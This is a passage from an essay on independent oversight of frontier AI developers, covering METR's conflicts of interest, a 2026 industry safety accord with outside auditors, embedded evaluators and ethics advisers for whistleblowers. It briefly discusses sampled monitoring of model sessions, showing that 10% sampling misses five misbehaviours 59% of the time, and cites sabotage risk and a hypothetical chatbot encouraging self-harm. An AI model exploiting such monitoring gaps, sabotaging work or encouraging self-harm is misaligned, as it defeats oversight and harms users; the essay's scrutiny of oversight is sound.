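METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, and says independent funding helps keep its research accurate. It does accept large numbers of free "tokens", the units of text that developers charge for when people use their models.

Donors can also connect an evaluator to a developer. METR has received grants on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led an early round of investment in Anthropic. METR refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, but its rule does not mention investors. Tallinn may want this scrutiny to be strict, since he has warned about the dangers of AI for many years. Even so, an evaluator in this position knows that one of its supporters would lose money if it persuaded the public that Anthropic was reckless.

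This problem extends beyond nonprofits. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that a supposedly independent United Nations panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed companies the panel assessed.

People also move between safety organisations and developers. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Kyle Fish wrote about AI welfare with people from Eleos before he joined Anthropic, and later presented Anthropic's welfare results alongside Eleos at the NYU discussion. Such people know where to look and whom to ask. But an evaluator who hopes to work for a frontier developer, with shares as part of her pay, has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Safety organisations could require staff to declare any job talks with a developer and to stop reviewing that developer at once.

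The fear of losing access may matter more than money. METR carried out 12 of its 15 listed evaluations in partnership with developers. The three it did independently all covered Chinese models from DeepSeek or Alibaba that anyone can download. METR can also test an American company's public product without permission, but it cannot read the company's internal reports. If a developer ended the relationship after a harsh review, METR would lose the evidence that makes its reviews valuable.

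METR replies that accurate and impartial assessment is its highest priority, and that it will disclose any conflicts it cannot remove. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had never meant to claim that it audits anyone or provides "meaningful oversight or accountability". This is fair, although a developer can still gain credit from METR's name among people who have not read that post.

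METR's detailed criticisms of Anthropic are decent evidence that it does not simply write what the company wants. They don't rule out bias, because METR accepted the main conclusion of both sabotage reports, though it may well have been right to. Developers also choose when to invite reviewers, and are more likely to do so when they expect a report to hold up. A contract that guaranteed access for several years, whatever the reviewer found, would solve part of this problem. Giving similar access to several organisations that did not share donors would also help.

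### The outside auditors due by the end of 2026

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed a voluntary AI safety accord with President Trump, promising to make outside scrutiny routine. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company sets up controls to monitor its models, an internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the company's directors receives the reports.

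The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may start a month before there are standards to audit against, and there is no deadline for them to finish.

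This is still a real change, because outside checks will no longer depend on a company choosing to invite them. Anthropic's trustees, for example, could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not, as *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) pointed out.

The accord creates no legal duties, though, and Trump called it only morally binding. The auditors will report to the company's directors, and none of the four layers includes a commitment to publish their findings. The government has also kept its framework for reviewing frontier models secret. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of AI policy advocates asked Trump to publish it. Outsiders cannot judge a review without knowing what the reviewers were supposed to look for.

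Anthropic's models improved greatly while governments debated what to do. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, described politics as very slow compared with AI. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, outlines a law that would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the laboratories.

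An evaluator who works in a developer's offices could hear about an incident on the day it happened and see a new model long before its release. She could also work on questions that METR wants to study and that are hard to answer in three weeks from a set of documents, such as whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm without anyone noticing. But she might come to think of the people she evaluated as colleagues. Moving evaluators to another company every year or two would reduce this risk, though they would lose some of their knowledge of the company they left.

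None of these people would replace an ethics adviser. Suppose a company monitors a random 10% of its model's sessions, and the model misbehaves in five of them. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the five is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

An auditor can confirm that the company monitors 10%, and that its software detects misbehaviour in that 10%. An ethics adviser should ask whether a 59% chance of missing all five is acceptable, and who would be hurt. She can also ask whether the company should rent its model to makers of companion chatbots at all. All six companies could meet every deadline in the accord without discussing that question.

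### A contact for worried staff

An outside adviser can also be a contact for employees with concerns, as one member of Axon's board was.

In 2025, METR asked Anthropic whether anyone had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report, and that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage. This answer was somewhat narrower than the question, and a company may receive no reports either because nothing is wrong or because nobody trusts the channel. An adviser can learn more by privately asking a few employees whether they know how to raise a concern and whether they would dare to.

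The company should tell all employees who the adviser is, promise not to ask who has contacted her, and state in their contracts that talking to her does not break their duty of confidentiality. Staff need to know this before they speak to her. Her own contract should let her keep names from the company and go to a regulator if she learns of a serious danger. Without the right to go to a regulator, she might have to stay silent about an employee's evidence of a crime or risk being sued.

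Employees who report a risk to an outside ethics adviser may have less legal protection than they expect. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people in the company with the power to act. An outside adviser is none of these, and she should say so at the start of the first conversation. She should also suggest that the employee see a lawyer before handing over any documents.

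An adviser can also expose her source by accident. Suppose the chatbot company hires a sixth person to read user reports, and this employee privately tells the adviser that the bot has twice encouraged someone to harm himself. If the adviser rings the founders the next morning to ask about self-harm, they will know who spoke to her. The adviser could avoid this by asking the same questions every month from the start, including one about self-harm and one that requires the founders to show her the relevant conversations. Nobody could then tell from her questions whether anyone had spoken to her, though a danger to a particular user might be too urgent to wait until the next month.
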